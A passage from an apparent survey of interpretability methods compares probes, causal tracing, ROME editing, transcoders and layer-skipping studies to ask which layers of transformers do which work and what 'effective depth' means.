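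However, the probe is only weak evidence for layer 5, and we could not have singled out that layer without the intervention. The probe's accuracy averaged 94.4% over layers 0 to 6 and 98.2% over layers 7 to 15. In the early layers, it beat probes on random directions by at most about one standard deviation. A probe on the full state scored 100% at all 32 layers, because the two tasks use different words.

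The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate run with a slightly different protocol, the same removal lowered accuracy by 13.2 points instead of 27.6. The navigation questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The drop below that, to 42%, probably means that the model often failed to give a usable answer, which need not reflect a loss of spatial information.

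BAGEL, the second model, has one path for understanding images and another for generating them, and both feed the same language model. For the understanding path, a probe along $v$ reached 72.9% at layer 27, which was 2.65 standard deviations above random directions. But removing $v$ from layers 21 to 27 had no selective effect on the spatial task. The control task lost 7.3 points more than the spatial one with $\alpha = 0.3$ and 10.9 points more with $\alpha = 0.5$, but neither difference was statistically significant.

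The information might have been spread over more than one direction, so Zhang and colleagues also removed larger subspaces. Removing 16 directions lowered scores by 19.7 points on the spatial tasks and 32.3 points on the controls. They conclude that spatial information in the understanding path is entangled with general abilities. Removing the direction for the generation path did have a selective effect of 16.8 points, but it also lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points, so that direction is not purely spatial either.

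In a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the removal and probe results concern different tasks, so they do not conflict, although they resemble the reverse mismatch. Removing $v$ after layer 8 cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 82.2% to 6.5%. A probe along $v$ at that layer scored only 54.0%, while probes along random directions averaged 82.5%. However, the probe had to distinguish navigation questions from logical expressions, and removing $v$ hardly affected navigation in this model.

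### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

The best-known dispute of this kind is about where language models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing, which uses three runs of the model. The first run processes a prompt such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands, and records every state. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, so that the model usually loses the answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one state to its value from the first run. The indirect effect of that state is the probability it recovers for the correct answer $o$:

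$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP sublayers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject.

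The forum post *But is it really in Rome?* points out that tracing for sublayers restores ten neighbouring layers at once, so a peak marks a range of layers rather than a single layer.

To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues edited a fact in a single MLP. They treated its output matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. Their method, ROME, finds a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a chosen new answer, then changes the matrix to

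$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the factor $C^{-1}$ limits the change to other memories. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

A successful edit to a layer does not show that the layer held the original fact. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit would work even in layers that never stored the fact.

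Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the link between tracing and editing fact by fact. They chose 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and edited it at nine layers. They measured edit success as the gain in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible gain. At layer 6, the default for ROME, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

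ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested the finding with three other editing methods and four other editing goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the correct answer on the same noisy input that tracing uses.

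"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) concludes that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows which states carry a fact through the network, whereas an edit shows where a new vector can override what other layers supply. If so, the tracing results may be sound and still be a poor guide to which layer to edit.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion for attention heads. They edited 16 of the 1,024 heads in the language model Alpaca-7B to make it more truthful. When the edit simply added a fixed vector to each head, the 16 heads with the most accurate probes did far better than random ones. When they instead optimized the edit for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well, and both sets matched an edit of the whole model. Editing a single head was also enough for five of 24 heads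 chosen at random, none of which had high probe accuracy. The heads with the most accurate probes had done better at first because the simple edit used the same activation statistics as the probes.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localisation can help if the researcher looks for the right thing. They edited facts about which sport an athlete plays in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned only the MLPs in the layers where a probe for the sport rapidly becomes more accurate, rather than choosing components by tracing effects on the output. These edits carried over to multiple-choice questions better than edits to any other choice of components, by more than 40 points. They then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the forgotten facts returned, compared with up to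 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.

This does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who mostly measured whether an edit works, whereas Guo and colleagues measured whether the old fact is gone. After edits guided by tracing, probes could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, which suggests that the edits had mostly changed how later components extract that information. However, the choice of components made little difference when the task was to change every athlete in one sport.

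Later results vary with the model. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), the layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order. Tracing, a gradient method and the removal of MLPs all identified early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with this range but did not match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by trying edits directly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) likewise compares eight ranges of layers on 1,000 edits each. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes choosing the layer from gradients instead of tracing. For editing a model, trial edits on a sample of facts are the most direct evidence.

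### When a single layer is the wrong unit

Methods can also disagree because the function is spread across several layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced knowledge of general rules in three language models. The effect peaked in earlier layers for a rule's formula and its description in words, and in middle layers for particular instances of the rule. Knowledge of the rule therefore can't be attributed to a single layer here, and an edit in one place could leave the model's statements inconsistent.

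Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, drop the assumption that a feature belongs to one layer. An ordinary transcoder approximates an MLP using only features detected in the same block, whereas the cross-layer version, as *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes, lets features from earlier blocks contribute too. If $z_k$ holds the feature activations at block $k$, the output of the MLP in block $l$ is approximately

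$$m_l \approx \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{k\to l}\,z_k + b_l.$$

Suppose blocks 5 to 9 all strengthen the same feature. Skipping any one of them might do little harm. Ordinary transcoders would need five separate features to describe this, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature, detected at block 5, with five output vectors. The terms $W_{k\to l}\,z_k$ then form a table of each block's contributions to each later block.

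Such a table credits a feature to the layer where it is first detected. Block 9 still contains the weights that produce its output, and deleting the block still removes its contribution.

The replacement network may also work differently from the original. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) substituted both kinds of transcoder for the MLPs of an image model. The two kinds gave similar accuracy, which stayed close to the original model's when they replaced only late blocks but fell when they replaced every block for all tokens. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer one division into features over the other, and the explanation is least reliable for the early layers.

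*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises the further possibility that many transcoder features are really single neurons. The paper measured how closely transcoders for Gemma 3 models reproduce an MLP's response to small changes in its input. In late layers, the features that match neurons accounted for nearly all of the agreement. A sparse subset of the model's own neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Features may still be a better unit than layers, but those in a learned dictionary are not necessarily the units the network uses.

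### Tests with a known answer

A more direct check is to apply a method to a network whose mechanism is known. A researcher can write the weights by hand, compile a short program into them, or build in a part that cannot matter. Alain and Bengio took the last approach by bypassing half of a 128-layer network, and their probes passed the test.

The example network allows a harder test. Insert a backup directly after block 1 that adds the product of the first two coordinates only if the third coordinate is zero. In the intact network the backup adds nothing, because block 1 has always acted first. The measures then give:

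| Measure | Block 1 | Backup | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe gain (points) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average direct contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip effect (points) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Shapley value (points) | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The probe gain and the direct contribution succeed at finding the block that computes the answer in the intact network. The skip effect fails completely at this task, because the backup takes over whenever block 1 is missing. Skipping both blocks together lowers performance by 50 points, which reveals the planted redundancy. The Shapley value cannot distinguish block 1 from the backup, because the two are equally useful in every combination. If the task is instead to find blocks that can be deleted one at a time, the skip effect is the measure that succeeds. Anyone designing a known-answer test therefore has to specify which task the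 method is meant for.

Knowing the training data is not enough for such a test. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applied causal tracing to a two-layer transformer trained on synthetic facts, and found a larger effect for the first MLP than for the second. This fits the results from large models, but the network had learned its own way of storing the facts, so nobody knew in advance which MLP was correct. In a hand-built network the correct layer is known, but the features are usually few and neatly separated, so a method that passes may still fail on a language model, which makes a pass less informative than a failure.

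Benchmarks on real models have to rely on something other than a known answer. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark ranks a network's components by a method's scores, keeps the top $k$ and replaces the activations of the rest with those from another input. If $s_k$ is the resulting margin for the correct answer and $n$ is the number of components, faithfulness is

$$F(k) = \frac{s_k - s_0}{s_n - s_0}.$$

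The main metric is the area under this curve as the fraction of components kept rises to 1. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking for this purpose by repeatedly drawing a random $k$ and adjusting the components' scores so that the top $k$ preserve the answer. Its method scored 5.6 on average, against 1.95 for the next-best method.

An average faithfulness above 1 means that the reduced network favours the correct answer by a larger margin than the full network does. A method can therefore score higher by leaving out components that oppose the correct answer, even though the full network contains them. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the margin has no upper limit and that even a random ranking scores about 0.25, so they add a second measure based on how often the reduced network still favours the correct answer. They also found that attribution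 methods disagreed mainly about MLPs, so rankings of MLP sublayers need the most checking.

### What a sound claim reports

A claim that a layer performs some function is possible to check only if it comes with the following details:

- The score, and the exact model. In *Moir* (2026), the tracing peak for facts in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.
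- The unit, including the number of layers if the method restores several at once.
- The inputs and token positions. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was phrased.
- The baseline, and how strong the intervention was.
- Controls that show what an arbitrary choice would have produced. When Zhang and colleagues put the removed direction back into Chameleon-7B one layer later, accuracy recovered by 8.0 points. Random directions of the same size recovered 6.8 on average, so the recovery says little about that particular direction.
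- The results of at least one other kind of method, including any that disagree, with the question each one answers.

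## A worked case: what the later layers of language models do

A language model runs every layer for every token, so deleting the second half of its layers would save close to half of the computation. Some studies suggest that this half does little, while others find single layers in it that the model cannot do without. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests these studies use.

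Doubts about how much the later layers contribute grew out of pruning experiments. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers without much effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Csordás and colleagues note that this did not hold for mathematics.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad and colleagues skipped single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The models were sensitive to these changes in the first and last layers but robust to them in the middle. They also divided the layers into four stages, which Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*. The first layers join tokens into meaningful units, and the next ones build features. Later layers gather these features into candidate next tokens, and the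 last ones suppress irrelevant features to settle the prediction.

Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for the width of the stream and of the MLP sublayers. They did not control for training data, so other differences between the models may explain part of this correlation.

### The second half of Llama 3.1 70B

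Csordás and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer language model from Meta. The relative norm of each layer's addition was fairly steady through the first half, then dropped sharply near the middle, with the largest drop in the attention sublayers. It rose again only in the last few layers.

A layer's relative norm should decline somewhat with depth in any residual network. If every layer added an independent vector of the same length, the stream after $l$ layers would be $\sqrt{l}$ times as long as one addition, and the next layer's relative norm would be $1/\sqrt{l}$. That gives 0.20 at layer 26, 0.16 at layer 41 and 0.11 at layer 80, which is too gradual a decline to explain a sharp drop.

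The cosine between each addition and the stream changed at about the same depth. It was briefly positive near the start, mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and then abruptly turned positive. If features are roughly perpendicular, the first half of the network mostly erases features already in the stream, and the second half strengthens existing ones.

To find out which layers depend on one another, the researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changed:

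$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}.$$

The bars mark states in the run with the skipped layer. The researchers also measured how much the output probabilities changed. For both measures, they kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a deep computation might need some late layers only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the contributions of later layers considerably, but skipping one in the second half changed them little. The late layers were still about as important as the early ones for the output probabilities, even though the layers after them hardly used what they computed. The example network is an extreme case, because skipping any block lowers accuracy but never changes what another block adds.

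Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had barely any effect, except for a few layers near the top. Late layers therefore matter for the current prediction but hardly at all for the internal processing of later tokens.

The architecture accounts for part of this result. A layer's contribution at one token can reach later tokens only through the attention sublayers of the layers above. Layer 80 has no layers above it, so it cannot affect later tokens, and layer 70 has only ten. But the effect already fell near the middle of the network, where about 40 attention sublayers remained.

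In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) took a GPT-style model and suppressed what attention brings in from the context, starting at a chosen layer and continuing to the top. Starting at a later layer generally changed the predictions less, although this varied from token to token.

Finally, Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens, which uses the model's output head to turn intermediate states into token predictions. The KL divergence between these predictions and the final output began to fall near the middle of the network, and the overlap between their top five tokens rose sharply. They conclude that the second half of the network refines the probability distribution for the current token. However, the logit lens can misread earlier states, so the change may partly reflect where the format of the residual stream begins to match the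 output head.

"Refining" a prediction can also include deciding the answer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to track models' predictions across layers on multiple-choice questions. The valid options usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the model, and the second half settled the choice between them. Even a small shift in probability from one option to another can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

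Most of these measurements on Llama 3.1 70B used ten GSM8K problems. The skipping tests report the largest effect found, so adding prompts could raise the values but not lower them. Ten school mathematics problems may not include a case in which later tokens depend on a late layer.

The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and in the instruction-tuned 70B model, and weaker in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers seemed to collect information without using one another's outputs from earlier tokens, and the model began combining information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. Its late layers still had little effect on later predictions.

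### Whether deeper models compute anything new

If the extra layers of a deeper model carried out new kinds of computation, some of its states should be hard to predict from a shallower model. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers they trained a linear map $F$ from the small model's state $h^{\text{small}}_k$ to the large model's state $h^{\text{large}}_l$, and measured the relative error

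$$\frac{\lVert h^{\text{large}}_l-F(h^{\text{small}}_k)\rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{large}}_l\rVert}.$$

Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond roughly to layer 24 of the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. Lange and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks, whose distances to the labels nearly coincided when plotted against relative depth.

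The test could miss a small but important difference. If a new feature made up 1% of the squared length of the large model's state, a map that missed it but predicted everything else would have a relative error of only 0.1. Even a good linear map shows only that the small model's state contains the same information. The two models may have computed that information in different ways. The maps took 80 GPU-days to train, and Csordás and colleagues tested only this one pair of models.

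Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) looked at more model sizes in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*. They turned three of the measurements into numerical rules. Effective depth is the layer at which the cosine turns from negative to positive, the layer at which the readout's KL divergence falls below half its maximum, or the layer at which the top-five overlap first exceeds 0.3. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, these layers lie at the following shares of the total depth:

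| Model | Layers | Cosine rule | KL rule | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Under the cosine rule, the share hardly changes with model size, while the number of layers after the switch grows from 7 to 17. Hu and colleagues infer that larger models have more layers that do not help to compose features. Under the readout rules, however, the 32B model uses more than 90% of its depth, so the last column alone gives little reason to think that the model wastes layers.

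The cosine rule counts every layer after the switch as ineffective, although strengthening a feature can change the answer, as doubling the label did in the example network.

The evidence for a stable share is also weaker than the table suggests. The two smallest models have the same number of layers, so the comparison covers only three depths. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, the cosine turned positive at 61% of the depth on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, but at 43% on GSM8K. For a 1.5B model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the KL rule gave 75% on HellaSwag and 7% on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially the readout rules, are somewhat unstable.

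### Whether harder problems use more layers

A problem with several dependent steps should need more layers, because each step needs the result of the one before. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score in the same way as Tenney and colleagues' expected layer, but weighted each layer by its importance, such as its average effect on later layers at future tokens. The score rises when late layers matter more. It did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. They used 20 examples for each level of difficulty.

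They also used residual erasure, which replaces one token's state with an average, to find the layer up to which each token affected the answer. In a basic arithmetic problem, all the tokens stayed important until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, regardless of which step they belonged to. If the model solved the steps one after another, the tokens for later steps should have stayed important into later layers.

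Hu and colleagues likewise found no consistent difference in how much of their depth models used on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth either. They probably reason better because they write out more steps, and each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers.

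Curth and colleagues controlled the difficulty more tightly. Each of their stories gives a chain of 2 to 10 family relations and ends just before the word for how two of the people are related. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then the word that completes "Elizabeth is Michael's" is "daughter". The answer is always one token, so the model has to work it out without writing intermediate steps.

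The logit lens test used 100 stories for each length. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also solved few of the problems.

Curth and colleagues then changed one relation in a story and restored the original state at a single token and layer. If restoring the state at the changed word no longer brings back the original answer, the information has already moved to other tokens. In longer stories, the information moved at earlier layers, and the models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens. This experiment used at most 30 stories per model and story length.

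The evidence became clearer after Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, answers to longer chains appeared in later layers, especially in the larger models, and the models used much more of their depth to combine relations. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than any in training. Fine-tuning only the attention sublayers with LoRA, a lighter method, avoided both problems. The logit lens showed the LoRA models solving short and long chains at about the same depth, but the patching test still showed them using more layers for longer chains.

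One possible reason is that a model that must still handle ordinary text cannot devote its early layers to reasoning about families. Consistent with this, Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps, but that fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on arithmetic had only a marginal effect.

Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the variation because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. Gupta and colleagues' results show why averaging matters. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token fact reached the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. These average to less than 20, although the decisive first token took around 27 layers. If harder questions have longer answers with more easy tokens, the average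 depth could fall as difficulty rises.

### Scoring by likelihood or by generation

Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two of the scores use the likelihood that the model assigns to given answers. By these scores, only removing the earliest layers did much harm, and most of the others looked dispensable. The third score uses answers that the model generates, and by this score removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial losses.

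A likelihood score can miss damage because it compares only the listed options. Suppose that removing a layer moves 60% of the probability to a meaningless token but leaves option C, the correct answer, ahead of A, B and D. The model still gets the question right under likelihood scoring, but if it generates its most likely token, it gives no usable answer.

Small errors can also build up during generation. The skipping tests of Csordás and colleagues compare two runs on the same text, so a wrong prediction at one token never becomes input for the next, as it does when a model writes its own text. If removing a late layer changed the chosen token only 1% of the time, a 200-token solution would be unchanged in just 13% of cases. Many changed words would be harmless, but a wrong digit could ruin everything after it. Late layers can therefore strongly affect later tokens through the words the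 model has written, even when they have almost no influence through the internal states.

Removing a single layer of Qwen3-8B could lower its accuracy on GSM8K, where it writes out its solutions, by more than 50 percentage points. Song and colleagues name layers 6, 23 and 35 among the most damaging to remove, and conclude that reasoning depends on middle and deep layers. But the model's 36 layers are numbered from 0, so layer 6 is early and layer 35 is the last, where Lad and colleagues had already found language models to be sensitive. Only layer 23 is direct evidence that a layer between the middle and the end is indispensable.

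In layer 35, removing certain single attention heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others had little effect. Song and colleagues call the first group reasoning heads. The model could also need these heads to write any coherent text. Testing their removal on a generation task without reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

The location of the sensitive layers also varied between models. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, it was most sensitive to losing early and middle layers, with accuracy drops of 60 points or more. A version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 had higher accuracy and was slightly more robust to losing deep layers, but was still vulnerable to losing early and middle ones.

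How important a layer appears depends on the task as well as the scoring. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points when the model had to look up a value in a list, and removing any later layer made almost no difference. On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test scored by likelihood, removing a layer lowered accuracy by no more than about 8 points, but the losses extended into the middle layers. MathQA and GSM8K differ in their questions as well as their scoring, so the MMLU comparison is better evidence that scoring alone can change which layers look important.

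### Protein, tabular and looped models

Similar patterns appear in protein models, which are transformers that treat a protein as a sequence of amino acids. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 of these models from seven families in *From Words to Amino Acids*. Many of them predict hidden amino acids using those on both sides, so "later tokens" has no direct meaning. For those models, the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at other positions, where the amino acids were hidden.

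In most model families, skipping late layers had little effect on the rest of the computation. The contrast between early and late layers grew with model size in the ESM2 family, but not in ProGen3, which activates only some of its weights for each token.

ESM3, which also takes in protein structure, was the main exception. Its ability to predict the effects of mutations hardly improved over the first 60% of its layers and rose mostly after that. In those first layers, its states for a protein's sequence and its structure were very similar. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form before the main computation begins. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the second half of every transformer is less important.

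In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six models for tabular data. Skipping an early layer usually did the most harm, while later layers largely made up for the loss of a middle one. The last layer mattered less than it does in language models. The early layers also mattered less in two models that process the table more thoroughly before the first transformer layer.

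They also trained a small model that applies one layer six times. It performed almost as well as a six-layer model with about five times as many parameters, while a model that applied the layer once did clearly worse. For this model and task, six steps of computation were necessary, but six different sets of weights were not. Layers that appear redundant in a test may therefore be repeating a computation that the model still needs.

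Looped language models run a group of layers several times, so "late" can mean late in the whole run or late within one loop. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unique layers from virtual layers, which are single executions of a layer. Two unique layers run eight times make 16 virtual layers.

In most of the looped models that Blayney and colleagues examined, each loop repeated the stages that an ordinary model goes through once, so a layer near the end of the loop plays a late role every time it runs, even in the first loop. Huginn-0125 did not match the stages of any ordinary model they compared it with. Ouro's stages drifted when it ran more loops than it had in training, so even its unique layers do not have fixed roles.

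### Effective depth depends on the test

The effective depth of a model is the number of its layers that do substantial work by a stated test. Without the test, the number has no definite meaning:

| Test | Layers that count as effective |
|---|---|
| Skipping changes the current prediction | Nearly all layers of Llama 3.1 70B |
| Skipping changes later layers' work at future tokens | Roughly the first half of Llama 3.1 70B |
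| The layer comes before the cosine turns positive | 73% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on GSM8K |
| The layer comes before the top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 | 95% of the same model on GSM8K |
| Removal lowers the likelihood score on MMLU | Mainly the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B |
| Removal lowers the generation score on MMLU | Many middle and deep layers of these two models as well |

The best-supported claim is that models need their first few layers. It holds for both likelihood and generation, and for most language, protein and tabular models, with exceptions such as ESM3. The claim that late layers contribute little to the internal processing of other tokens also holds across many models, but the evidence comes mainly from tests that skip layers on fixed text.

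The later layers matter when models are tested on generation, even though they can seem dispensable when models are tested on likelihood. Tests on single tokens also found differences in the depth that models use for different problems, which averages had hidden. The share of effective layers has been found to stay constant as models grow, but so far only in one family of models and mainly with one rule.

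Even in the example network, effective depth ranges from zero to three, depending on the test. All three blocks count if the test is whether skipping them lowers accuracy. Only block 1 counts if the test is whether a block improves decoding of the label, and none counts if the test is whether skipping a block changes what later blocks add. The depth score also depends on how importance is measured. It is 1 with probe gains, 1.5 with Shapley values, 1.75 with skip effects and 2.1 with distance reductions.
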